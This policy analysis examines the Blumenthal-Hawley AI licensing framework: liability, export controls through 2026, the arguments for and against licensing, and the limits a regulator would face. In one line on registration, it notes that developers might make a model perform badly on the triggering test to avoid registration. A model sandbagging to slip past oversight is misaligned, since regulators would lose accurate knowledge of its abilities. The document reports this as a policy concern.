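Hawley weakened his case by presenting an unsettled legal question as though the companies had already won it. He told the Senate that parents could do nothing in court if a chatbot encouraged their child to commit suicide. But he also said that he had asked every company witness that year whether Section 230 covered AI, and that "they all said no." If the companies were right, parents could already sue, and the bill would mainly have spared them an argument about immunity at the start of the case. That would still have helped, since such arguments can take years.

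The episode also shows that liability could be pursued separately from licensing. Three months after publishing the framework, Hawley tried to pass its Section 230 proposal by itself, assuring his colleagues that the bill contained no regulation and no new standards. He and Blumenthal returned to liability in separate bills in 2025 and 2026.

### Export limits under a separate heading

Under the framework's third heading, the senators call on Congress to keep certain countries from getting advanced AI models, the hardware and equipment behind them, and "other technologies," through legal tools such as sanctions and export controls. The restrictions would cover transfers to China, Russia and other adversary nations, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations. The senators didn't list the countries in that last group, which could include some friendly to the United States.

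Export controls have their own licenses, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants, often for particular goods going to a particular buyer. A company licensed under the framework to develop a model would still need an export license to send a controlled chip to China, and a chipmaker might need export licenses even if it developed no models. CSET discussed licensing together with accountability for harm, and national security separately, which matches the framework's layout.

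Lawyers at Crowell & Moring understood the passage as a call to use existing trade controls. Blumenthal seems to have wanted more. At the September hearing, he described the Biden administration's October 2022 rules, which blocked sales to China of some high-performance chips and the equipment to make them, as "a first step" under existing law. Those rules dealt with physical goods. Blumenthal pointed out that most AI companies rent computing from cloud providers, and he wanted to stop anyone from using rented machines to get around the controls. There was also no specific export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, until January 2025.

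Hawley went further and pressed Brad Smith to close Microsoft's research centers in China. He suggested the company could afford to leave, since Smith had put China's share of its revenue at 1.5 percent. Smith answered that American companies operating in China were better off with their data in an American company's data center than in a Chinese company's.

### Nvidia's chokepoint argument

William Dally of Nvidia, which sells many of the chips in question, doubted that export limits would work. "No nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development," he testified. Blumenthal had compared AI to nuclear technology, where the United States limits the sale of a few items that a weapons program can't do without. Dally replied that AI has no such item, because other companies in the United States, Asia and Europe also make chips that can run it. He said American chips might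 be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from those companies.

His second step was that chips are useful because of the programs engineers write for them. In his example, if the standard AI chip came from Singapore, engineers everywhere would start writing programs for it, and leadership in the field would move there. An export ban could therefore end the United States' lead without keeping AI from anyone.

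Smith called this an important point but didn't accept that it settled the matter. He said that a company or a country should be clear about how it wants people to use its technology, and that protecting other people's rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business."

He also made the only proposal at the hearing that tied a license to exports. He suggested a single set of controls for chips, cloud computing and models. If the government had qualms about a country, it might let Nvidia ship chips there only for a data center run by a trusted company "that is licensed, even here, for that use." The company would have to know its customers, run the model securely and block certain uses. This would have made a license a condition for exporting, and the framework has no similar provision.

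### Export rules in late 2026

The executive branch has since extended the chip controls without the framework or its oversight body. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and closes much of the gap Blumenthal had described. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will supply a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Data centers that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. The requirement doesn't apply to the recommendation systems that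 online shops and social media companies use.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," the bureau's measure of chip power. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, a standard chip for training AI in 2023. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

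This is some evidence against Dally. If Chinese companies could easily have bought equally good chips elsewhere, the bureau would have had little reason in 2026 to worry about smuggling and rented data centers. But Johnson also notes that China is building up its own AI chip industry, which fits Dally's prediction that other countries' chips would take over if American ones became unavailable.

The rules for model weights have moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and added controls on some weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it and removes the export category for weights.

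The government has still tried to control individual models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned the models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The models ran on servers that the company controlled, so the directive treated online use as an export.

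For a few companies, then, an export license can keep a model off the market until the government agrees, as many people expected the framework's license to do. The export license may also face the same constitutional objection. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, and argues that any system for licensing them should include free speech protections in case they do.

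### Which links are explicit

The framework explicitly makes only audits part of licensing, and license applicants are the only companies it clearly allows the oversight body to audit. The same body would have a role in both licensing and liability, but the framework doesn't connect a company's license to its liability. The passage on export limits is on the same page, but the framework states no connection between those limits and either licensing or liability.

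The framework's export provisions did not affect how licenses worked. Licensing depended more on the liability provisions, which contain the oversight body's only stated power to act against a company. Without them, the body could still have audited applicants and presumably turned them down, but it would have had no clear way to punish a company that ignored it.

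## The case for requiring a license

Supporters of the framework wanted a regulator that could act before a model hurt anyone. None of them set out the whole argument in one place, but their statements fit together in four steps:

1. Some of the harms AI can cause are severe and hard to undo.
2. Lawsuits come too late to prevent those harms.
3. Before release, the developer knows more about a model than anyone outside the company.
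4. The developer should therefore have to show that the model is safe before releasing it.

The Center for AI Policy made the fullest argument that some harms can't be undone. Senator Hawley complained that remedies come too late, and the director of Georgetown's CSET described how little testing software gets before release. Brad Smith of Microsoft concluded that permission should come first. Senator Blumenthal responded to the objection that existing law is enough.

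### Blumenthal's cars and medical devices

Blumenthal opened the September 12 hearing by answering colleagues who saw no need for new rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he agreed that federal law already banned unfair and deceptive competition and regulated airlines and drugs, but said nobody would conclude from this that cars and medical devices need no safety rules of their own. Similarly, he said, a ban on discrimination at work doesn't remove the need for one in voting. He wanted "risk-based rules" for AI, targeted at the particular dangers involved.

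This is a good answer to the claim that general law is enough, but it doesn't show that the specific rules should include a license. His two examples differ on this point. American carmakers certify for themselves that new models meet federal safety standards, and they don't need an agency's approval before selling them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers, while many simple ones, such as bandages, need no review. The device system is probably closer to what Blumenthal had in mind, since it sorts products by how much damage a failure could do.

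### Harms that money can't repair

The Center for AI Policy gave reasons to require approval of advanced models before release, as the US does for pacemakers but not for cars. It wrote in October 2023 that such models were already developing dangerous abilities, including helping non-experts cause pandemics, and that AI could pose catastrophic risks within 3 to 10 years. A court can make a bank compensate someone it wrongly refused a loan, but it can't reverse the release of a virus.

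The claim about pandemics was stronger than that of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who told the senators in July that widespread help with biological attacks was two or three years away. But the Center's argument doesn't depend much on the exact date. The Center also pointed out that leading companies struggle to predict when a model will gain a new skill, so waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting too long.

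The Center concluded from this that risk management "cannot be optional." Companies already knew some useful methods, such as risk assessments and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Several had promised the White House that summer to use red teaming. But a voluntary promise doesn't bind a company that never made it, and a single careless developer could cause a disaster. When the Center for AI Policy (2025) later published a model bill, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called it unreasonable to bet the world's future on every frontier developer always being perfectly responsible.

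William Dally of NVIDIA accepted some licensing without sharing these fears. He told the September hearing that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was science fiction, but he thought that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing and certification "when necessary." A supporter can therefore base the case for licensing on ordinary failures, such as a medical program that recommends the wrong procedure, without predicting a catastrophe.

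### Why lawsuits may come too late

At the same hearing, Hawley brought up a *New York Times* journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that only about 20,000 people had access to the chatbot at the time, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break it, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem by the next day. Hawley objected that the fix came "after the fact" and said he didn't want children to be the company's guinea pigs.

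Hawley made this complaint while demanding a higher age limit, not while arguing for licenses, but it applies to any remedy that starts after someone has been hurt, including the lawsuits he generally preferred to regulators. As he had argued in May, the threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand. That threat works less well if the company doesn't expect to pay.

Developers might not have to pay for the harm their models cause. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023), given to a House committee in June, CSET's executive director complained about user agreements that let software companies "off the hook" when something goes wrong. The Center for AI Policy noted that someone who misuses a model to cause great harm may have too little money to compensate the victims, who would then go unpaid unless the developer were also liable.

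The Center wanted to reform liability as well as require licenses. Its proposals included joint and several liability, which would let victims collect the full amount from the developer even if someone else had misused the model. They also included strict liability for developers whose models cause more than $100 million in tangible damage, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But no liability rule can make a company pay more than it has, so only prevention can address harms larger than that.

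The Center argued for strict liability partly on the grounds that AI changes so fast that any specific standard of careful conduct could be obsolete within a few years. This is also a problem for licensing, since license conditions would go out of date unless the oversight body kept revising them.

### What the developer knows

Murdick compared software with food, drugs and finance, and said that companies often release software without thorough testing. He described a range of approaches, from releasing software with little testing to the rigor of clinical trials, and placed the United States at "one extreme end," the less rigorous one. He didn't say that AI should be tested as rigorously as drugs are in clinical trials.

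A drug company runs its own clinical trials and gives the regulator the results. This makes sense because the company has the drug and knows how it was made. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it has the model, the training data and the test results, which outsiders lack. If a regulator had to prove danger before it could act, it would depend on evidence held by the company it was trying to stop. A license requirement gives the company a reason to hand that evidence over, because it needs the regulator's approval.

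But the developer may not know enough either. Smith (2023) admitted in his written testimony for the September hearing, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, that the limits of a highly capable model may become clear only in practice, for example through a controlled release to users. Bing's behavior with the journalist fits this description, since Smith told Hawley that Microsoft hadn't envisioned that use.

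Smith wrote that the possible effects of these models were too "unknowable" to leave to self-regulation alone, which he saw as a reason to require licenses. This uncertainty also limits what a license can achieve, because a developer can show that it searched hard for dangers and found none, but may still have missed some. Smith's written proposal allowed for this by including monitoring after release.

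### Smith's driver's license

Smith told Blumenthal that a licensing regime was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but would not be enough to address every issue. He wanted it to cover the most advanced models and the riskiest applications. Existing agencies such as the FDA would continue to regulate their own fields.

Smith called the need for permission "real accountability." His comparison with a driver's license is mostly about the burden of proof, since the applicant has to show competence before any crash has happened.

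The driving comparison is less useful for designing the test itself. Driving examiners can learn from a long record of crashes, and they broadly agree on what a competent driver does. In 2023 there was no such agreement about a model like GPT-4. Smith acknowledged part of this problem when Senator Ossoff questioned him. He said that to keep the government from slowing everything down, licensing would need industry standards for training, national regulation, and international coordination like that in civil aviation since the 1940s.

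In writing, Smith gave the license three goals:

- Highly capable models should meet defined safety and security objectives. Developers might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities at several checkpoints, and have both their own and outside experts test the model before release.
- Developers and regulators should share information quickly. The regulator might also limit how a company releases a model, depending on the risks that remain.
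- Countries with similar aims should be able to accept each other's safety findings. Smith's example was an airplane that can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit over the Atlantic.

This goes well beyond what the senators had written. Notice before training, in particular, would let a regulator question developers while they were still planning a model.

Smith's proposal was also narrower than the senators' in one respect. He wrote that most AI models do a single kind of task, such as translating text or recognizing patterns in images, and need no new legislation. But facial recognition, the framework's example of a high-risk use, is a way of recognizing patterns in images. He may have meant that Congress should regulate the risky use and leave the underlying model alone. For applications, though, he mostly asked in his written testimony that the government enforce existing law,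 which already forbids, for example, a bank that uses AI to evaluate mortgage applicants from discriminating by race.

### Licenses for data centers

Smith also proposed licensing the operators of data centers where highly capable models are trained and run, which the framework doesn't do. To get a license, an operator would have to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. It would also have to know who its customers were, much as banks check theirs to prevent money laundering.

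This license would matter because developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed data centers, as would anyone using AI to control designated critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The data center operator could then serve as a backup. If an AI system managing a grid started disconnecting hospitals and its developer's built-in shutdown control didn't work, the data center would need its own way to stop the system. Smith compared such "safety brakes" to Elisha Otis's elevator brake, which catches the car if the cable fails. He conceded that relatively few AI systems had that much control over critical infrastructure in 2023.

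The proposal has a practical advantage over licensing developers alone, because a large data center is expensive, stays in one place and has a known owner, while a finished model can be copied and moved. But the proposal would do little about a small, dangerous model that someone runs on their own computer.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in licensing. It developed AI models, sold access to its own and OpenAI's, and rented out the kind of data centers that Smith wanted the government to license. If developers could use only licensed data centers, Microsoft would probably be among the first companies able to offer them. It also had the staff and money to handle a complicated application, which was part of why critics argued that licenses would protect established companies.

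Smith anticipated some of this. He told Ossoff that a license shouldn't be so hard to get that only a few big companies could manage it, and he raised the possible effect on open-source models in his written testimony. His proposals would also have put real duties on Microsoft. Still, his endorsement is weaker evidence than one from a company that stood to lose business, and so is Sam Altman's request for licensing in May. The arguments have to be judged separately. The Center for AI Policy, which reached a similar conclusion, was a nonprofit funded by private donors and had no models to sell.

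### Which models the Center wanted to cover

The Center for AI Policy, which was concerned about catastrophe, endorsed five elements of the framework: licenses for advanced general-purpose models, required safety practices, an oversight body that monitors AI, liability for developers, and controls on the spread of advanced AI abroad. It did not specifically endorse licenses for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

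The Center wanted the oversight body to keep adjusting the criteria a bill would set. Like Altman, it expected more efficient algorithms to weaken any fixed limit on training compute, so it wanted the criteria to reflect both what a model can do and the number of operations used to train it.

The group's own attempts show how hard this is. When the Center for AI Policy announced its launch in 2023, its draft criteria included a score of 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It set this just above the 68.9 percent scored by Llama 2, then the best open model. Commenters replied that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored higher and were far from dangerous. They also objected to a threshold based on the amount of training data, and the Center dropped that threshold.

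The Center defended a wide definition, arguing that it determined which models the authority could examine, not which ones it would restrict. It said it planned to move to tiers, under which less capable systems would be subject only to a reporting duty. These tiers would have separated registration from licensing more clearly than the senators did.

One commenter suggested relying on training cost alone and thought $10 million was a reasonable threshold. The model bill that the Center for AI Policy published in April 2025 used training cost but exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion. Above that threshold, independent auditors would have to confirm that a model had adequate safeguards. A new federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. This is a complete version of the gate that Smith had described, but it would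 cover far fewer companies than the senators' wording.

### Defining harm before licensing anyone

CSET's support was more conditional. Its comment on the framework cited Murdick's June testimony in favor of a possible new agency to license AI software, but Murdick had been cautious. He said Congress might need to update existing agencies' powers "or even create a new one," and he listed questions to answer first, including who would pay for a new agency, how long it would take to set up, and how to stop large companies from capturing it.

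CSET's condition that Congress first define the harms it has in mind matters because the definition determines what a developer has to show, and a model could easily pass a test for one harm and fail a test for another. If Congress is worried about pandemics, the developer needs biologists to check whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. If the worry is discrimination, the developer needs to compare the model's decisions about different groups of people.

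CSET had already started on the definitions. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, presented a common framework for analyzing harm from AI. According to CSET's summary, *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), the framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. That distinction matters a lot for licensing, because a licensing body has to make decisions about harm that may occur, while a court deals mainly with harm that has. Records of past incidents can help a licensing body with familiar problems, such as mistaken facial matches, but they are of little use for judging the risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

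MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. But The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes definitions of AI incidents as "inconsistent and unclear."

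Recorded AI incidents have risen sharply. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) links the increase to wider use of AI and suggests that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. This gives supporters some reason to want stronger rules, but wider use would produce more incidents even if each system were as safe as before.

Lawmakers have partly avoided the problem by focusing on a few extreme dangers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US bills that all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and often use training compute to decide which developers have duties. Those dangers are easier to define than unfairness or loss of privacy. A license based on them alone could cover the developer of GPT-4 but would leave out a company selling facial recognition to the police.

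## The case against licensing, and for other tools

Limiting licenses to a few extreme dangers would spare most companies but wouldn't satisfy the framework's critics, who disagreed about what was wrong with licensing. Free-market and civil liberties groups expected licenses to protect companies that were already ahead. IBM and Nvidia wanted rules for risky uses of AI. Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor at the September 2023 hearing, wanted Congress to go well beyond audits and assessments.

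### Who can afford a license

Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, published *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* the same week in May 2023 that Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. It called the idea Altman's "regulatory moat," a barrier that keeps competitors away. It argued that OpenAI, with billions of dollars in support, could pay for the lawyers, testers and paperwork, while a startup with a better product would have a reason to stay small.

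Altman had suggested lighter rules for startups below a threshold. If Americans for Prosperity was right, that wouldn't help much, because the lighter rules would stop applying just as a startup became large enough to compete with OpenAI. Suppose that meeting the license conditions costs $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup that had raised $10 million would spend half of that in the first year. The burden could be this uneven even if the regulator treated every applicant alike.

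The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, came to much the same conclusion in July. It predicted in a memo to Congress, *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that a commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech." EFF said in an article that month that a license could be prohibitive for independent open-source developers. Many of them give their models away, so they have no sales revenue to pay for an application.

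The memo also argued that open development produces AI experts who don't work for large corporations, and that policymakers need such experts to oversee the technology. A licensing requirement that drove them out of the field could leave the regulator more dependent on the companies it licensed.

Both groups were writing before the framework existed. The technology blog Techdirt responded to the framework itself in September, but its article *Two Of The Absolute Worst Senators On Tech Policy Team Up* didn't mention moats or capture. The article argued instead that licensing, liability and audits would kill American innovation in AI and hand the technology to China. It said nobody is good at weighing the risks and benefits of a fast-changing technology, so early rules tend to guard against unlikely harms and give up real benefits. It preferred to let people experiment while the consequences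 were watched more closely, but it didn't explain who would watch them.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that licenses protect incumbents. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites research linking physicians' lobbying to a higher probability that a state licenses health care occupations, and a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure includes research and development as well as approval, so it is weaker evidence against licensing than it may seem. Studies have also found that the quality of service improved when licensing was introduced in health care fields that previously had none.

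The moat argument can be made even if Altman was sincere. In a commentary on a later White House proposal to vet AI models, the Washington think tank AEI accepted that his concern about safety was genuine but still expected pre-release compliance costs to favor companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

Altman's later behavior doesn't settle whether OpenAI wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, for a hearing mostly about beating China, Fortune (2025) found his testimony "worlds away" from his request for licenses two years earlier. If keeping out competitors was the main motive, OpenAI had a reason to keep asking for licenses. But it might also have noticed that Congress had lost interest in them and asked for something else.

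### What conflict-of-interest rules can fix

The senators responded directly to the charge of capture by requiring strong conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules can deal with an official who owns AI shares or hopes for a job at Microsoft, but they don't address the cost of a license.

They also leave other ways for companies to influence a regulator. An official with no shares and no plans to leave could still base the national testing standard on Microsoft's procedures because those are the ones Microsoft has shown her. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of the article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, reports that 158 organizations lobbied on AI in 2022, up from 30 in 2017, and that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs took government jobs. A regulator with few experts of its own has to get much of its information from the industry.

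Two other parts of the framework help with this. Data access for independent researchers would give the oversight body a second source of information, and private lawsuits wouldn't depend on the body at all. Neither measure makes a license cheaper, which would have required lighter requirements for smaller or less risky developers. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (2023), two groups that supported the senators' general approach, called for a "tiered" licensing regime, but the framework has no tiers.

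Americans for Prosperity also worried about the opposite problem, that politicians would control the companies. It asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would get a license for its chatbot, GIPPR. An official with no financial interest in the decision could still dislike a chatbot's politics, so conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't help here either. A bill would have needed narrow grounds for refusing a license and a right to appeal to a court.

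EFF compared a license for generative AI to government control of printing presses, and noted that American courts have long treated computer code as speech. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered this objection to model licensing and concluded that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but doesn't rule out regulation. The objection is therefore a reason to draft the license carefully and focus it on dangers like help with weapons instead of on what a chatbot says about politics.

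### Rules for uses instead of models

IBM's Christina Montgomery had told the senators in May to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. In the executive summary of its memo on the hearing, Akin Gump wrote that witnesses had advocated licensing and transparency requirements, without noting her dissent from Altman and Gary Marcus on licensing.

The case for her approach is that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. A model that suggests dinner recipes can make mistakes without hurting anyone. If a landlord uses it to choose tenants, the same rate of mistakes could keep people out of housing. A rule for tenant screening would cover the landlord whether the software used GPT-4 or a simple formula, and it would not apply to recipe suggestions.

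EFF supported rules of this kind for automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice. In some cases it wanted laws that weren't about AI. A general privacy law, for example, would protect people's photographs from misuse by any company, whether or not the misuse involved AI.

Different uses of AI also require different expertise to regulate. The day after Altman's testimony, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected that a general AI regulator wouldn't understand the details of each industry (ITIF, *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate*, 2023). Health care and transportation already have regulators with that knowledge.

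Guha and colleagues explain why it is hard to design a test for a model without considering how it will be used. Crash tests work because engineers know what a car is for and can imitate common accidents. But GPT-4 is a foundation model, which its developer trains on general patterns and other people then adapt to many purposes. Researchers call such models "taskless," a term for which the article cites an IBM guide that Montgomery co-wrote. A regulator can't easily set a passing grade for a product with no particular task.

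Later research has mostly followed this advice. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target use cases and impact, and use technical proxies for risk only sparingly.

### Dally's human in the loop

William Dally of Nvidia, who was open to stricter licensing in high-risk sectors, also wanted rules to depend on how AI is used. In his September testimony (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript), he pointed out that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. He thought the government could effectively regulate a model's use and deployment but would struggle to regulate its creation, because people who couldn't build it in the United States would build it elsewhere.

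He dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction on the grounds that people decide what a model is connected to. A model takes an input and produces an output, he said, and it can't cause harm unless someone connects that output to something harmful. For critical applications, he wanted a person between the model's output and the system it affects. In a power plant, for instance, the model could recommend shutting down a turbine, but an engineer would have to press the button.

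Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true." Dally corrected him, saying he had used the term only for general AI beyond human control, not for autonomous AI, since self-driving cars already existed.

Dally's safeguard depends on companies choosing to keep a human between the model's output and any harm. Having an engineer approve every recommendation is slow and expensive, and a company under pressure may decide that the model is reliable enough without one. The safeguard also assumes that the human wants to prevent harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen in order to hurt people, the human in that position is the person who intends the harm.

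The framework's high-risk trigger and human-review rule reflect much of the use-based argument. The remaining disagreement is about the other trigger, which covers general-purpose models like GPT-4.

The Center for AI Policy defended that trigger on the grounds that general-purpose models were becoming dangerous in themselves. It mentioned that they could help people cause pandemics and run large spear-phishing campaigns, in which a criminal sends each victim a personalized fake message. A rule about uses works well on a bank, which regulators can find and which has compliance staff, but a criminal will hide what he uses a model for. The last chance to limit the harm he can do may therefore be before the developer releases the model.

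In response to the pandemic case, Guha and colleagues discuss an MIT exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that Congress might do more good by regulating the laboratories that can produce pathogens and the suppliers of their materials, since there are fewer of them than there are copies of open models.

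The Wikipedia comparison applies only to the chatbots tested, and models have become much more capable since. The point about laboratories holds up better, because even very good instructions are useless to someone who can't get the materials. But Congress could control both, and stricter rules for laboratories wouldn't stop spear phishing.

### Hartzog's "half measures"

Hartzog disagreed with almost all of this. He told the September hearing that no technology is neutral, and he rejected the idea that blame lies only with bad users. Facial recognition, he said, gives power to whoever is watching, and generative AI replaces workers. He complained that AI policy so far had consisted mostly of industry-led approaches, which he called "half measures."

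He included audits, assessments and certifications among them. He also criticized three popular promises. Transparency, he said, lets people see what a system does but doesn't hold anyone accountable for it. Ethical principles are easy to adopt, and ignoring them carries no penalty. Even removing bias can backfire, he argued, because a surveillance system that works equally well on everyone is a more effective tool for controlling people.

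Hartzog defined half measures like these as necessary but not sufficient, and said they can give people the illusion that they have done enough while the business model stays the same. He didn't name licenses, and he applauded the senators for using many different tools. Still, his criticism applies fairly directly to their license, because its conditions require a company to maintain programs but not to make a safe product.

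He warned that industry turns procedural checks into "box-checking exercises." Suppose Congress wants hiring software to treat applicants fairly. It can't define fairness for every job, so it requires vendors to have a bias assessment program. A vendor hires a consultant, who designs an assessment that the software is likely to pass. An auditor confirms that the vendor carried out the assessment, but nobody checks whether the software rejects qualified people. When a rejected applicant complains, the vendor presents the assessment and audit as proof that it behaved responsibly.

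A vendor can pass without lying if the standard is vague and the vendor has some influence over how it is assessed. Guha and colleagues likewise warned that audits could become "rubber stamps" if standards are malleable and companies pay the auditors.

To go further, Hartzog wanted lawmakers to regulate how companies design AI systems. He suggested borrowing from product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective design. Someone suing over a companion chatbot could then argue that it was defective because the company designed it to discourage teenagers from logging off. He also cited a consumer protection theory under which companies can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive people. It might apply to a voice-cloning service that sells mainly to scammers.

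He also asked for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies couldn't negotiate away. A duty of loyalty would require a company to put its users' interests ahead of its own, somewhat as a lawyer must put a client's interests first. If a user told a chatbot she was short of money, for example, the company couldn't use it to steer her toward an expensive loan in return for a commission from the lender, even if the terms of service disclosed the commission.

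Finally, Hartzog wanted Congress to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He proposed bans on biometric surveillance in public spaces, emotion recognition, predictive policing and social scoring (rating people on their general behavior).

The other participants welcomed Hartzog's warning against half measures more readily than his proposals. Brad Smith of Microsoft agreed with Hartzog that this was no time for half measures, then urged the senators to go ahead with their framework. Senator Mazie Hirono said she wasn't sure what avoiding half measures meant for a technology that anyone could use for anything. Smith answered that somebody would have to define the term, but that everyone could probably agree half measures weren't good enough.

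Blumenthal replied by warning against a "false sense of comfort" and said an oversight body would need strong enforcement powers, enough resources and the will to act. The senators' framework already included some of what Hartzog wanted, such as private lawsuits and direct prohibitions on certain deepfakes, but not a duty of loyalty or a ban on any kind of surveillance.

Hartzog's remedies also have problems. Design liability still requires an injured person to sue, often years after the harm. Bans need definitions just as licenses do. A ban on emotion recognition, for example, would have to settle whether a call center could use software to detect angry customers. When the hearing turned to election deepfakes, Hartzog was nervous about banning whole categories of political speech. He also doubted that any government could track every copy of a model, and feared how much surveillance it would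 take to try.

### Could a licensing body do the job?

Guha and colleagues, a team of lawyers and computer scientists based mostly at Stanford, asked whether a regulator could carry out the main proposals, which were disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They discussed the senators' framework by name. They looked for two ways a rule can go wrong. It may not reduce the harm it is meant to address, or it may reduce that harm by sacrificing something else people value, such as privacy or competition.

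They found licensing the hardest to run, partly because the body must decide in advance what counts as a good model. It must then decide which updates need a new license. Developers often change their models to fix bugs or keep up with new conditions, and an update can introduce new risks. Requiring approval for every change would delay fixes for dangerous faults, but if no changes needed approval, the model on sale could soon have little in common with the one that was licensed.

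The FDA already has this problem with medical devices that use AI. It had approved 950 of them by August 2024, the first in 1995. It has started to let manufacturers describe some future updates in their original applications, so that one approval covers them. Describing updates in advance is easier for a device that reads X-rays than for a chatbot, whose developer may not know what people will use it for next month.

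The FDA's record also gives an idea of how long licensing could delay AI models. Its median review time for standard drug applications was 10.1 months in 2018, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4 about four months after ChatGPT. The FDA's review time was much shorter than in the late 1980s, though researchers thought the agency might have saved time by relying on less evidence.

Registration requires less work from a regulator, but Guha and colleagues found problems with it too. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had more than 120,000 of them, and a broad rule could give the oversight body more forms than it could handle. A narrow rule could miss dangerous models, because users can improve a model after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. Developers might also avoid registration, for instance by making a model do badly on the test that triggers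 it.

A filing requirement also has to be enforced. Sponsors of clinical trials must report their results to a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. In one sample of trials, almost 55 percent had broken the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone.

This is a stronger case against assuming that a licensing body would work as soon as Congress created it than against licensing itself. Many of the difficulties would be smaller if the license covered only a handful of very advanced models, although the team doubted that the number would stay small as cheaper models improved. The FDA, though slow and imperfect, does manage to license products that keep changing.

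### Incident reports and lighter registration

Guha and colleagues preferred to start with tools that would help the government learn more about AI. They recommended mandatory and voluntary reporting of incidents, from a wrong diagnosis by medical software to a model that helps design a pathogen. An agency would pass each report to whichever regulator covered the problem, and reports that fell outside every regulator's authority would reveal gaps in the law.

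Light registration would support this. If three hospitals report strange advice from three different products, a register could show that all three products run on the same model. The regulator would then know which developer to call and which other hospitals to warn. This wouldn't require the regulator to judge the model safe beforehand.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also treats registration of the most advanced models as something to build before the detailed rules, because governments need ways to produce and apply rules as well as the rules themselves. Gillian Hadfield had proposed a national registry in July 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Guha's co-authors, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Their proposal would have barred anyone from operating or using an unregistered model. The senators' licensing paragraph contained no prohibition,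 even though licensing is a heavier tool than registration.

Guha and colleagues suggested using private auditors under government supervision, citing the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government wouldn't have to examine every model itself, and the auditors would answer to someone besides the company paying them. This would reduce the risk of auditors approving models without proper scrutiny, but only if the supervisor had a clear standard to enforce.

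They opposed a new "super-regulator" because it would have to take over powers from existing agencies or share them, and either could start a turf war. They cited the Department of Homeland Security as a warning, since many people, including some of its former officials, thought its creation had worsened coordination between agencies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) also rejected licensing, as impractical and anti-competitive, but supported a dedicated regulator to develop and enforce AI standards.

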